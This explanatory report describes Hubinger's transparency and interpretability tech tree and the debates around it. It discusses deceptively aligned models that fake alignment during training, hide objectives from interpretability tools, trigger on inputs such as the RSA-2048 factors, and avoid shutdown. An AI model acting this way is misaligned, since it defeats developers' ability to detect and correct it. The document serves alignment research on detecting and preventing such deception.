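# Evan Hubinger's transparency and interpretability tech tree as a tool for planning research

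## What is the tech tree, and which distinctions is it built on?

The transparency and interpretability tech tree is a diagram of eight problems in AI safety research that shows which depend on which. Evan Hubinger published it in June 2022 in his post *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research. Hubinger studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, when he wrote *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), and later moved to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

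"Transparency" and "interpretability" both refer here to the field of understanding what a neural network computes by studying its internals. The term "tech tree" comes from strategy games such as Civilization, in which a player must research bronze working before iron working. Hubinger's tree orders levels of understanding in the same way, from explaining a single part of a network to training deception out of a network that is trying to hide it. He presented the tree as his own forecast, and he expected parts of it to be wrong and encouraged other researchers to propose alternatives.

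A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the signals reaching it by the weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Developers start with random weights and define a loss, a score for how bad the network's outputs are. Then they run gradient descent, which repeatedly works out what small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes all the changes at once. The resulting network, or "model", does its job without anyone having decided how. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that researchers know exactly what happens in a network mathematically but don't know what it means.

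A circuit is a group of neurons, with the connections between them, that together do a job a person can describe. Hubinger gives an example in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), his summary of Olah's thinking, written when Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI. Image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the two detectors into one for dogs in general.

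### Why Hubinger drew the tree

Gradient descent changes a model's internals, but developers ordinarily see only the outputs and the loss. Hubinger argues that if they can't observe how their training choices affect the model's internal structure, they have no feedback for correcting it and must get it right on the first try. He is very sceptical that humanity can do that with almost anything, if only because nobody will foresee some of the problems. Olah had already compared interpretability to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf, because developers can inspect a finished model before releasing it and, if it has learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. Hubinger wants developers to be able to inspect a model during training.

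Hubinger concedes in a footnote that transparency tools would be no help if they showed developers the true odds of a good outcome but gave them no way to change those odds.

He also names other things that success probably requires. The leading developers would have to agree to use the tools, and they would need a training goal, which is a description of the kind of model they want training to produce. Of all these conditions, he considers transparency the hardest to replace and the least likely to be met by default. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lent support to the claim about defaults in 2025, when he wrote that AI as a whole was "further ahead than our efforts at interpretability" and advancing very quickly, though he thought interpretability research was now on the right track. It is harder to establish that nothing else could replace transparency. The obvious substitute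 is to test how a model behaves, but that would not be enough if a model could pass every test and still be dangerous.

### Three routes to a transparent model

The tree builds on three ways of making a model understandable, which Hubinger calls "my transparency trichotomy". He set them out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In *Transparency Trichotomy* (2021), Mark Xu credits Hubinger with the three ways and works out their strengths and weaknesses.

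Inspection transparency means examining a model after training it. Xu's example is a study of the image network InceptionV1, in which researchers examined the first layer and judged that 28 of its 64 features were Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle. Work like this requires a lot of human judgement, so it takes more effort as networks grow.

With training-enforced transparency, developers add a term to the loss that penalises the model for being opaque. This scales better, but somebody has to turn "easy to understand" into a formula that gradient descent can use, and Xu expects any such formula to be fairly simple and imperfect. Gradient descent can then lower the penalty without making the model any clearer.

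Architectural transparency means choosing a kind of model that people can follow by design, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions.

Hubinger mostly leaves architecture out of the tech tree. He thinks it is worth pursuing and expects it to matter, but doubts that it can provide all the transparency developers will eventually need. He doesn't explain why, though Xu's post gives some reasons. When Xu wrote, no transparent architecture could compete with ordinary neural networks. Size is also a problem, since a person can read a decision tree with five variables but could hardly read one with five million. A component's label also doesn't prove much about what the component does. The game-playing system MuZero contains a "value net", but current training methods don't guarantee that it computes the value of a position and nothing else.

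Developers can also combine the routes. In the 2019 post, Hubinger imagines giving a model separate parts for its picture of the world, its planning and its objective. Developers would then inspect the model to check that nothing has leaked from one part into another, and reward it during training for being easy to check in this way.

A commenter on Xu's post objected that all three routes share a problem. Nobody can say what kind of understanding would be enough to rule out bad behaviour, the commenter argued, so nobody knows what to look for in a finished model, what to put into the loss, or what to build into an architecture. Xu agreed that this was more or less one underlying problem, and that the post made almost no progress on it. The objection also applies to the tech tree, because Hubinger specifies how much of a model the understanding has to cover and what pressure it has to withstand,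 but gives no general account of when someone has understood a model.

### Training on a tool's output

Hubinger adds two terms about training. One is training process transparency, which means understanding how and why a model's internal structures arise during training. For example, a researcher who inspects a trained image network may find a dog detector. With training process transparency, the researcher would also know when the detector formed and what in the training images or the loss caused it.

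A transparency tool is robust to training if its answers stay true even when developers train a model on those answers. Hubinger's example is a model that cares about gold coins. Suppose a tool correctly detects this and the developers don't want it. They might add a penalty to the loss whenever the tool detects an interest in gold coins. Gradient descent can then lower the loss by removing the interest, or by changing how the network represents it until the tool no longer detects it. A robust-to-training tool would still detect the disguised interest, so the model could avoid the penalty only by losing the interest. A weaker tool would give the same reading in both cases, so training on its readings may make it unreliable without the developers having any way to notice.

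Robust-to-training transparency is easy to confuse with training-enforced transparency, which Hubinger originally called "training transparency". With training-enforced transparency, developers train a model to be readable, whatever it turns out to contain. Robust-to-training tools would let them train a model until the tools gave a particular reading, such as "doesn't care about gold coins", and the reading would still be true. Olah and his coauthors had already warned that, without such tools, developers who optimise a model to look right in their interface may end up with a model that fools them.

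### Best case and worst case

Best-case transparency is understanding some chosen part of a model well. The researcher picks the part, and can start with whatever looks easiest. Worst-case transparency is being able to say whether a property exists anywhere in the model. Hubinger writes a typical best-case claim as

`is_cat_detector(neuron_8_10)`

which means that one particular neuron detects cats. The worst-case counterpart is

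`∃n: neuron, is_cat_detector(n)`

where ∃ stands for "there exists", so that the whole line means that some neuron, somewhere in the network, detects cats.

A "yes" to the worst-case question can be cheap, since a researcher who stumbles on one cat detector has finished. A "no" is another matter. To deny that any neuron detects cats is to assert of every neuron that it doesn't:

`∀n: neuron, ¬is_cat_detector(n)`

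A researcher who has explained 99 per cent of a model's neurons still can't assert that the model has no cat detector, because the detector may be in the remaining one per cent, or may not be in any single neuron. Hubinger points out that deception could come from the interactions between parts that researchers understand well individually.

Covering the whole model also takes a reliable check for each part of it. *The Story So Far*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers build a detector for cat-related thoughts by having a model think of cats in various contexts and recording its internal activity. Since they won't have tried every context, the model may still be thinking about cats in a way the recordings didn't capture, even if the detector finds nothing.

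In a footnote, Hubinger connects the distinction to the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks logical statements by their quantifiers ("there exists", "for all"). He places best-case properties at the bottom level (Σ⁰₀, or equivalently Π⁰₀) and worst-case properties at all the levels above. This is better read as an analogy, because statements that quantify only over a bounded range also belong at the bottom level. A network has finitely many neurons, so strictly speaking the cat-detector question belongs there too. It is hard in practice because there is so much to check.

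Hubinger had distinguished best-case from worst-case transparency a year earlier, in a proposal for automating the auditing of models, and noted there that most existing tools offered only the best case. Developers who want a safe model need worst-case transparency, because they have to know that no part of the model is dangerous. As an exercise, he suggests asking how well people understand more familiar things, such as companies or human-readable code. A programmer can usually explain what one function does, but certifying that a large program has no back door is much harder.

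### Deceptive models

The tree uses "deceptive" narrowly, for a model that looks aligned because it understands its training process and is playing along with it. The idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and several colleagues. A model might acquire an objective other than the one its developers are training for, and might also learn enough about its situation to predict that gradient descent would change this objective if the model acted on it. If it behaves as the developers wish for now, it keeps the objective.

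A model doesn't meet this definition just because it can lie. A chatbot may play a swindler in a story, or give a false answer because similar answers scored well in training, without acting on any understanding of how developers train it. A model is deceptive because of the purpose its good behaviour serves, so it might complete training without producing a false sentence.

Hubinger's 2019 post shows how badly behavioural tests could fail against such a model. A model might behave well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody could factor when Hubinger wrote. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes only one multiplication, so the model could easily recognise them. But its developers could not construct the input that would expose it, however many tests they ran, and someone might well publish the factors after the model had gone into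 use.

If models like this arise, testing their behaviour can't replace examining their internals. This is the best reason to call transparency hard to replace. The example doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a model. Hubinger regards deception as the biggest problem in alignment, but in the 2019 post he says that why anyone would end up with a deceptive model is a complicated question, and he leaves the argument to *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

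Deception is also a worst-case property. Researchers might recognize it in a model's internals, but they may not have an input that makes a deceptive model behave differently from an honest one. A deceptive model may also try to evade the tools. Hubinger therefore separates the worst-case levels that assume a non-deceptive model from those that don't.

### How to read the arrows

These distinctions give the tree two axes. The first is how transparency relates to training, and it runs from inspecting finished models, to understanding the process that produces them, to training on the tools' output without making the tools unreliable. The second is which cases the tools cover, from best-case transparency, to the worst case for non-deceptive models, to the worst case for deceptive ones. Hubinger merges two of the nine combinations, both for deceptive models, which leaves eight levels. He expects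 progress along the training axis to be easier.

An arrow means that researchers can't reach the level it points to without the level it starts from. It does not mean that the starting level is enough. To understand how a model changes during training, for instance, researchers have to be able to understand it at one moment of training at least. But they could understand finished models thoroughly and still have no idea why gradient descent produced them. Position on the page carries separate information: Hubinger draws the levels he thinks harder further down, whether or not an arrow connects them to the ones above. (In the text he does the opposite and writes of the harder levels as higher up the tree.)

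Hubinger expects researchers to solve pieces of different levels in various orders, although the diagram makes each level look either solved or unsolved. He admits that it is very unclear what "really solved" would mean, and thinks one could probably draw a further tech tree for the pieces inside each level. Work on some of the harder levels can begin at once, but he maintains that progress on the easier levels will speed up progress on the levels that depend on them. This claim is much weaker than a strict requirement to solve the easier levels first, and harder to test. One clear success at a hard level, with the levels beneath it unsolved, would refute a strict requirement but not the claim about speed, which one could judge only by following the research over several years.

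## What are the eight levels, and what would each do for safety?

The two axes make a grid of nine cells. In the table, X stands for any property researchers might look for in a model, such as knowledge of a particular fact. The questions paraphrase Hubinger's.

| | Inspection | Training process | Robust to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best case** | 1. What does this part of the model do? | 2. How and why did this part form? | 3. Can we train on our reading of this part and still trust the reading? |
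| **Worst case, non-deceptive models** | 4. Is X anywhere in the model? | 5. Why did X develop, wherever it is? | 6. Can we train X out of the whole model? |
| **Worst case, deceptive models** | (part of level 7) | 7. Is X there, and how did it develop, if the model is hiding it? | 8. Can we train X out of a model that is hiding it? |

Only one cell, the inspection of finished deceptive models, has no level of its own. Hubinger includes it in level 7 because he suspects that researchers can learn a deceptive model's worst-case properties only by understanding how training produced it.

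Level 2 needs level 1, and Hubinger expects level 3 to need level 2, because developers who train on a tool's output have to see how gradient descent changed the model in response. Level 4 extends level 1 from chosen parts of the model to the whole model, and level 6 does the same for level 3. He calls the narrower level a necessary step in both cases. Level 5 combines levels 2 and 4. By definition, a tool that works on every model also works on the non-deceptive ones, so level 7 includes level 5, and level 8 includes level 6.

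How far ahead a model plans can serve as an example throughout. Hubinger touches on this property at levels 4 and 6, but the following case is invented for this report. A model orders stock for a shop, and its developers want it to plan a week ahead and no further.

### Levels 1 to 3: chosen parts of a model

At level 1, researchers could reliably explain most of the main parts of most trained models. Hubinger's examples of great work of this kind were *Circuits* and *Transformer Circuits*, two series of articles that analyze the inner workings of image networks and language models respectively. The only obstacle he saw was scale. Enough people using the methods of 2022 might manage it for one very important model, but doing it quickly for any model would require automating much of the work.

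Hubinger puts level 1 first partly because researchers who have never properly understood one part of a network can easily fool themselves about the whole. With level 1, they could support a broad claim by pointing to particular circuits. But the direct gain for safety is small, because deception might lie outside the parts they understand, and even if they found it by luck, they couldn't be sure of training it away. Citing Nanda, he expects more from the indirect gains. Researchers could look inside a model to see why it gave a misaligned answer, and alignment research in general would go faster.

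In the shop, level 1 might reveal a circuit that compares possible orders by their effect on stock over the next seven days. Level 1 would not rule out another circuit that plans for next year.

Level 2 applies the same kind of understanding to training. Researchers could explain most of the important steps of gradient descent and say what in the data or the loss caused them. Hubinger's most prominent example is the "induction bump", which Catherine Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic had recently discovered. Transformers, the standard design for language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some become induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. For example, if "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, the head predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Olsson's group found that these heads develop during an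 abrupt change early in the training of essentially all such models. Hubinger wondered whether more complex behaviours, such as heads matching a pattern across two languages, develop in the same way.

He also counts research on which solutions gradient descent favours when many fit the data. *Deep Double Descent*, for example, describes how performance on a task can get worse before it improves as models get larger. He names no separate safety benefit for level 2, whose main use in the tree is to make later levels possible. The shop's developers might learn that the seven-day circuit formed when weekly sales reports entered the training data.

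At level 3, developers could train part of a model until their tools showed that it had some property, and the tools would still be right. Hubinger described progress here as essentially nonexistent. The difficulty is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. If researchers know why gradient descent changed a weight, they can tell whether the change made the model clearer or only exploited a flaw in the tool.

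Hubinger suggests an experiment that researchers could have run in 2022. One mathematical measure of an attention head tends to be positive when the head copies earlier words. A researcher could train a small model so that every head scores as a copying head, then examine what the heads do. The model might only copy, or it might do other things in ways that the measure doesn't detect. A more ambitious early goal is to use a transparency measure in training to remove a feature that every model trained without the measure develops.

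Even complete success at level 3 wouldn't do much for alignment directly, because it only lets developers enforce properties of the parts they picked. If they forced the shop's seven-day circuit to look only three days ahead, another circuit could take over the longer planning.

### Levels 4 and 5: the whole model, if it isn't deceptive

At level 4, researchers could reliably tell whether a model has a given structure or property anywhere in it, as long as the model isn't trying to evade their tools. They could tell whether it knows a given fact, which might solve the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows. They could also tell whether it contains an algorithm that searches for the best way to reach some objective.

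The tools need only work on models that ordinary training would produce, and they needn't keep working if their output is used to train the model. Developers may also choose an architecture that is easier to interpret, as long as the model remains competitive.

Hubinger found few examples of progress. He mentions forthcoming work by Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on "heuristic arguments", an attempt to reason about a network's behaviour from its weights without a full proof. ARC has since made it an aim to flag deception and train against the flags. He also thinks *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* might count. The paper looks for where a language model stores a fact, but only for facts that a known prompt already draws out. For further progress he recommends auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden property in a model and another tries to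 find it, because the second team can't choose to look only at the easy parts.

The post describes two routes to level 4. Researchers could extend level 1 until they understand every part of a model, then check the property directly. They could also go through level 3 and train the model to be transparent everywhere. Hubinger thinks the second route is more achievable, although he doesn't make level 3 a requirement.

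Level 4 would let developers detect every alignment problem other than deception, but not necessarily fix what they found. In the shop, they could find out whether anything in the model plans more than a week ahead. Level 5 would also let them see misaligned goals emerge during training and find out what caused them. They might watch planning over a whole year develop and trace it to a term in the loss that rewarded annual profit. Hubinger calls Level 5 an extremely impressive level of technology and cites no work that had reached any part of it. Developers still couldn't train on what the tools showed them, or rely on the tools if the model was deceptive.

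### Level 6: the tipping point

Level 6 removes the first of those limits. Developers could train a model for the worst-case properties they want, and it would really have them, as long as it never became deceptive. The shop's developers could train until no part of the model planned more than a week ahead. At this level, Hubinger starts to believe that solving alignment is "solidly within reach".

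The method he mentions is relaxed adversarial training, an idea of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that Hubinger developed in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and developers penalise the model for what it does on them. This fails if nobody can construct the input, as with the factors of RSA-2048. In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to describe a kind of input, such as "any text that contains the factors". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably once it is in use:

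`P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of [P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)]`

Here α is a description of inputs, P(α) is the probability that an input fitting it turns up, and the last term is the probability that the model misbehaves given such an input. The adversary looks for the α that makes the product largest, and developers add that largest value to the loss as a penalty.

Nobody can produce the inputs needed to measure the last term by running the model, so the overseer has to estimate it from the model's internals. Developers then train on that estimate, so the method needs tools that are robust to training.

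For problems other than deception, Hubinger considers level 6 sufficient if developers know what properties to ask for. He thinks finding a good training goal is easier than achieving the transparency, and lists some candidates that seem quite safe to him. One is a "direct translator", a model that answers questions by translating its knowledge into human terms. Another simulates alignment research, and a third imitates a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies.

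Level 6 tools don't work on deceptive models, but Hubinger proposes using them to prevent deception through precursor checking, which means testing for something that deception requires instead of for deception itself. A deceptive model behaves well now so that it can pursue its own objective later. If deception requires planning far ahead, developers could use these tools throughout training to keep the model from planning that far ahead, and it would never become deceptive.

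The tools would then never have to work on a deceptive model. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* contains a more general form of this idea, that a guarantee need only hold along the path training could take. Hubinger sketches how developers might stay on a safe path by using an earlier version of the model, which they trust, to help oversee the current one. If the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, the developers search back through the saved versions for the point where it began, and retrain from just before it. The checks must be frequent enough that the model can't learn to deceive the overseer between them.

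### Is there a precursor that deception can't do without?

Precursor checking works only if deception requires the precursor. Hubinger acknowledges this, and concedes in a footnote that a short planning horizon may not be enough to rule out deception. The footnote cites *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger, where "myopia" means caring only about the present step.

In one thought experiment, an agent can press a button that earns it 1 point now but loses it 10 points in the next round. An agent that cares only about the current round should press it. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for reward later, which is what a deceptive model does.

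A myopic agent might still refrain if it expects its earlier selves to have reasoned as it does. If it presses, they presumably pressed too, so it gains 1 point and loses 10. If it refrains, they presumably refrained too, so it ends up with zero. An agent that cares only about the current round is therefore 9 points better off refraining.

An agent's uncertainty about its own situation can have the same effect. Suppose that after round 1,000, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent, and an agent doesn't know which round it is in. If it thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance that it is past round 1,000, the expected loss is greater than the 1 point it would gain, so it doesn't press the button. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave deceptively because of what it could gain if training is over.

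A third difficulty is that a myopic model could still have any goal, such as never pressing the button or doing well in training. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this matters much in practice, because such goals seem more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and because they see no series of small improvements that would lead gradient descent to them.

These examples show that a short horizon doesn't logically rule out deception, but not that training would produce models that reason in these ways. A short horizon might still make deception much less likely, in which case Level 6 would reduce the risk without providing the guarantee Hubinger wants. Xu and Hubinger also admit that it was unclear exactly what myopic thinking is. If developers can't define it, even a tool that can find any property would be of limited use in checking for it.

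In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a broader difficulty. He argues that if deceiving its operators would advance an AI's objectives, and the AI has become good at exploiting useful facts in general, its skills will tend to combine in ways that exploit the usefulness of deception too, even though no single skill looks deceptive. If he is right, developers could hardly forbid those skills, because they also make the model useful. The argument has less force against a check on the model's objectives, because it assumes that deception would already serve them.

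Checking objectives could also rule out useful models. Many customers will want models that carry out projects lasting months, and a model limited to planning a week ahead might be safe but unable to compete. So developers need a precursor that is necessary for deception but not for useful work, and Hubinger doesn't claim to have found one.

### Level 7: detecting deception

At level 7, researchers could determine any model's worst-case properties and what happened to it during training, even if the model was trying to stop them. The shop's developers could discover that the model was planning for next year while behaving as though it planned for next week, but they couldn't necessarily train the longer plan away.

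Hubinger believes that level 7 is harder than level 6 because of what the tools have to withstand. At level 6, they have to withstand gradient descent, a simple process whose small local steps researchers could understand if they had reached level 5. At level 7, they have to withstand a deceptive model, which might reason as well as a person or better. Such a model could think in ways that are hard to detect even if it didn't know how its weights encode its thoughts.

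He gives two reasons on the other side. Gradient descent changes a model's internals directly, whereas the model has no such access to itself. Gradient descent also generally uses far more computing power during training than the finished model uses when it runs.

To support his ranking, Hubinger compares a deceptive model to a person facing a lie detector. He guesses that people could learn to beat any lie detector researchers could build with current neuroscience, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because researchers can examine a network's neurons much more fully than a person's, but a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person does.

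These arguments don't settle which level is harder, and Hubinger presents his ranking as a guess. His best reason for it is that researchers can record every step of gradient descent and take their time studying the record. The reasons against it concern how powerful gradient descent is, but a powerful process might still be predictable.

He also hopes that, with a good enough understanding of training, researchers would always see a model's planning for how to evade them. He weakened this hope three months later in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, pointing out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception at all. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model might behave well around its overseers because that is a good general strategy for gaining influence, without ever having considered what it would do if they were gone.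 Researchers would then have to recognise a disposition, because there would be no plan to find. Hubinger also says in the post that tools for uncovering deception in advance may never arrive, so he suggests that developers also look for precursors in models' behaviour, such as attempts to avoid being shut down.

### The reliance problem

Suppose researchers have reached level 5 but not level 7, and their tools find nothing wrong with a model. The result is correct if the model isn't deceptive, but a deceptive model may have evaded the tools. Tools at levels 4 and 5 can't establish whether a model is deceptive, so the researchers can't tell whether their tools are good enough for this model. Hubinger concludes that this calls into question whether anyone could ever use a solution to level 4 or 5.

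That seems too strong for results that find a problem. A deceptive model has strong reason to hide a dangerous objective and little reason to fake one, so developers could usually act on a warning. A result that finds no problem is harder to trust, and developers need to trust one before they release a model.

How much the problem matters depends on how common deceptive models are. If training almost never produced them, an all-clear from level 4 tools would usually be right. But *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which Hubinger published two months after the tech tree, treats deception as the default outcome. Someone who thinks deception is much less likely can rely more on levels 4 and 5 than he does, but would need evidence for that view from outside the tools.

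Level 6 might partly avoid the problem. Its tools don't work on deceptive models either, but if developers apply them from the start and keep a necessary precursor to deception out of the model, they have a reason to believe it never became deceptive. Levels 4 and 5 give them no way to enforce this.

### Level 8: training deception away

At level 8, developers could train on their tools' output even if the model was deceptive. If a shop model was hiding a plan for next year, they could remove the plan and know that it was gone. The tools would have to withstand both gradient descent and a deceptive model at once. Hubinger calls this the holy grail because developers could get whatever kind of model they were able to ask for, though they would still have to decide what to ask for.

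In *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, Hubinger doubts that developers could train deception out of a model that already has it, since the model would probably end up hiding it better. If developers found deception, he would rather they switched to a substantially different way of building AI, one whose chance of producing deceptive models was as independent as possible of the first.

A commenter on the tech tree suggested that level 8 was a little harder than necessary, because developers could prevent the precursors of deception instead of undoing deception afterwards. Hubinger agreed and replied that level 6 should be enough.

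## How has the tree been used to choose research, and what objections did it meet?

In 2022, Hubinger used the tree to recommend research. He thought solving the lowest levels was probably the most important work for the time being, and that level 1 was the most tractable and most likely to succeed. He also recommended working directly on level 4 through auditing games, and thought level 3 offered easy first experiments, such as training a model to have only copying heads.

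Hubinger recommends starting on levels 1, 3 and 4 together, even though the tree's arrows mark the later levels as dependent on the earlier ones. The advice is mostly consistent with the tree because he separates working on a level from solving it. The level 3 experiments would show how a measure fails when developers train on it, which doesn't require a robust tool. Auditing games aim at level 4, but a team that has to search a whole model will soon want better ways to understand its parts. Hubinger expects that any progress at level 4 will probably bring progress at level 1 as well.

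The tree does little to help researchers choose between projects. A researcher could cite the post to justify starting at any of the first four levels. The tree is more useful for judging the value of a finished project, because it shows which safety claims a given kind of understanding could support.

### Understanding as a condition for scaling

Hubinger himself used the tree to choose research. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a report on its safety tests, including one by ARC of whether the model could replicate autonomously. Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) welcomes such tests for measuring what a model can do. If a model holds back while developers fine-tune it on a task, it scores badly, and gradient descent pushes it to do better. But a model that only pretends to be aligned scores as well as one that is, so gradient descent doesn't correct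 it. Hubinger worried that the field would settle on behavioural tests by outside auditors who couldn't see a model's internals or its earlier versions. He thought that once passing those tests counted as being safe, it might be impossible to get developers to work on preventing deception.

Hubinger also proposed testing how well developers understand their models. They would have to show that they know what sort of model they have and why training produced it, and the standard would rise with the model's capabilities. He would accept any method that produced enough understanding, rather than requiring interpretability, partly because he expected the best methods to change.

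The obstacle is that nobody knows how to prove that they understand a model. Hubinger considered three candidates and found each insufficient:

- Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by scrambling whatever the explanation calls irrelevant and checking that the behaviour survives. As Hubinger understood it, a developer could pass by declaring the whole model relevant to everything.
- Auditing games measure how good a set of tools is across many models. They don't measure how well anyone understands the particular model a company wants to release.
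- Developers could be asked to predict how their model will behave in new situations. But they could do that by training a similar model and watching it, which would add no understanding, and they couldn't test the predictions that matter most, since a deceptive model may misbehave only on inputs that nobody can construct.

A researcher at Redwood replied that the group was trying to fix the first of these problems by penalising larger explanations. The group also required that an adversary could not change the result much by adding back parts classed as unimportant in the explanation.

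In a follow-up comment, Hubinger wrote that an evaluation should give worst-case guarantees and shouldn't be tied to a narrow range of inputs, and he pointed to the tree's discussion of best-case and worst-case transparency. Without such guarantees, understanding-based evaluations would have the same fault as behavioural tests, because developers might explain everything a model did on the test inputs and still not know what it would do on a rare one. The comment uses "worst case" in a slightly different sense, mainly to cover every input, whereas the tree uses it to cover every part of the model. The two senses are connected, since a part that is inactive on all the test inputs is easy to overlook.

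He also suggested partial tests. Developers might show that they can remove a behaviour purely by deleting training data, which would demonstrate that they know what the model learns from each example. If AI develops slowly enough, requiring a full explanation of every failure after it happens might even be sufficient.

In October 2023, Hubinger made these evaluations part of a plan for responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer commits to stop building more powerful models when tests find certain dangerous capabilities, and to resume only after meeting set safety conditions. By then Hubinger had joined Anthropic and helped draft its policy. He hoped governments would turn voluntary policies into law and require developers whose models might be able to take over to pass an understanding-based evaluation. Developers who failed would have to stop scaling and put their resources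 into interpretability. He linked to the tree and repeated its opening claim that he could feel good about humanity's chances only if people had powerful tools for seeing what models are doing during training.

The plan relies on an evaluation that nobody had designed. One commenter feared that the demand for concrete tests would lead people to adopt whatever they could already measure and mistake it for understanding. Hubinger answered that any account of success had to assume a solution to some unsolved problem, and that he wanted the policies to leave an explicit blank for that solution until someone found it. The politics also went less well than he had hoped. In early 2025, a reviewer of his post saw no likely way to get 80 per cent of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time, and doubted that governments would write them into lasting regulation.

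### What other researchers took from it

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, from July 2023, links to the tree and uses its term for understanding how a model's structures form. Hubinger commented on the planned experiments. The researchers trained small language models with three layers and 12.2 million weights on the WikiText2 dataset. They recorded how much each training example changed each weight, excluding the layers that convert words to numbers and back. These records took up about 882 gigabytes. The researchers then looked for words that recurred in the examples that caused the largest changes.

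One neuron changed sharply when the model trained on text containing "war". When the researchers switched this neuron off, the model started predicting "war" where it had predicted other words. Of all the cases in which it predicted "war" with the neuron on or off, 56 per cent changed. The neuron's activity in the finished model would not have revealed this link. Other results were weaker. For a neuron linked to sport, the same figure for "season" was 14 per cent. Switching off a neuron in an early layer affected the prediction of 330 words and symbols, but the researchers could have identified only eight of them from the training records.

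This is level 2 work on a very small scale, tying single neurons to single words, but its motive comes from higher up the tree. The researchers point out that someone can plant a back door that no efficient test of the finished model will find, and they argue that the only way to identify such a defect would be to watch it form. *Scaling Training Process Transparency*, a funding proposal on Manifund, makes much the same case about deceptive models. Both arguments are close to Hubinger's reason for thinking that level 7 can only be reached by studying training. The experiments don't test that idea, because none of the models had a hidden defect.

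Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to 21 areas of AI safety research that the funder wanted to support, also links to the tree. It cites Hubinger, among others, for the idea that researchers could analyse a network by tracking new internal structures as they develop, which is again level 2. This is a small part of a long document, and the funder chose its priorities on a different basis. Its favourite topics include finding or removing planted back doors, and using knowledge of a model's internals to do something useful, provided applicants compare their results with the best methods that don't use the internals. Work on how models represent features, which is much closer to Hubinger's level 1, is on the list but isn't a favourite.

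*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also describes progress in the field along several axes. The review, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, sets no fixed order in which the field must advance, and there is no evidence that its axes come from Hubinger's.

The documented uses are mostly of the tree's vocabulary and distinctions. None of the projects in these works was chosen because the tree's arrows showed it as the next step.

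### Do the lower levels help with the higher ones?

One commenter on the post rejected the tree's arrows. The commenter would have called best-case and worst-case transparency "partial" and "comprehensive", and thought that progress on the partial kind mostly doesn't address the hard parts of the comprehensive kind. The commenter also thought that tools robust to training would need a fundamentally different approach, and that understanding the training process wouldn't particularly help to build them. If the commenter is right, researchers could spend years on levels 1 and 2 and get hardly any closer to level 6.

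The commenter proposed other foundations. One is a way to find natural boundaries inside a network, around groups of neurons that affect the rest only through some limited channel. This would help with worst-case questions, such as showing that a model has no cat detector, because answering them requires ruling things out. If researchers know that a group of neurons connects to the rest only through one channel, they can ignore every interaction that doesn't pass through it. The next step would be to reliably connect structures inside the network to the things in the world that they represent. Alternatively, researchers could skip most of that and look only for goals, world models and search. They would first need mathematical definitions that capture the dangerous kinds of goal-seeking. The commenter doubted that this strategy would be enough for alignment.

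Hubinger replied that he would be very happy if the post provoked this kind of response, and encouraged the commenter and others to draw their own trees. He didn't defend the arrows in his reply, though his post does argue for the one from level 2 to level 3. The commenter didn't say what was wrong with that argument, so the disagreement remained one of differing expectations.

A second commenter found the tree very helpful as a roadmap but thought it left out how models would change. They would grow by orders of magnitude, and new architectures or learning algorithms might replace the current ones. The commenter suggested that researchers could probably reach level 6 quickly for simple image networks that recognise things like handwritten digits, but that this might not help with language models. In that case, findings about today's language models might not carry over to whatever is dominant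 in five years. Researchers would have to keep up with new models while progressing through the tree's levels, which could be much harder than a single tree implies.

Hubinger didn't say how much of the work researchers would have to repeat for each new kind of model, and a plan for the field would need some estimate of that. His definitions partly allow for differences between models, since level 1 requires an understanding of "most trained models", and success on one small network wouldn't count. But this requirement only makes the level harder to reach.

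### The missing level, and a possible shortcut

Robert Kirk, a PhD student at University College London, questioned Hubinger's decision to fold the inspection of finished deceptive models into level 7. Kirk called it "a bit of a brittle choice", because new information could easily overturn it. Hubinger's argument supports the view that understanding training would be enough to catch a deceptive model, but not that it is the only way to catch one. Hubinger didn't reply to this either.

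The separate level would matter in practice because an outside auditor, or anyone who downloads a model, may have the finished weights but no record of the training. If Hubinger is right, they can't establish that the model isn't deceptive, however good their tools are. The back doors that no efficient test can find are some evidence for his view, but somebody has to plant them deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training would hide deception as well.

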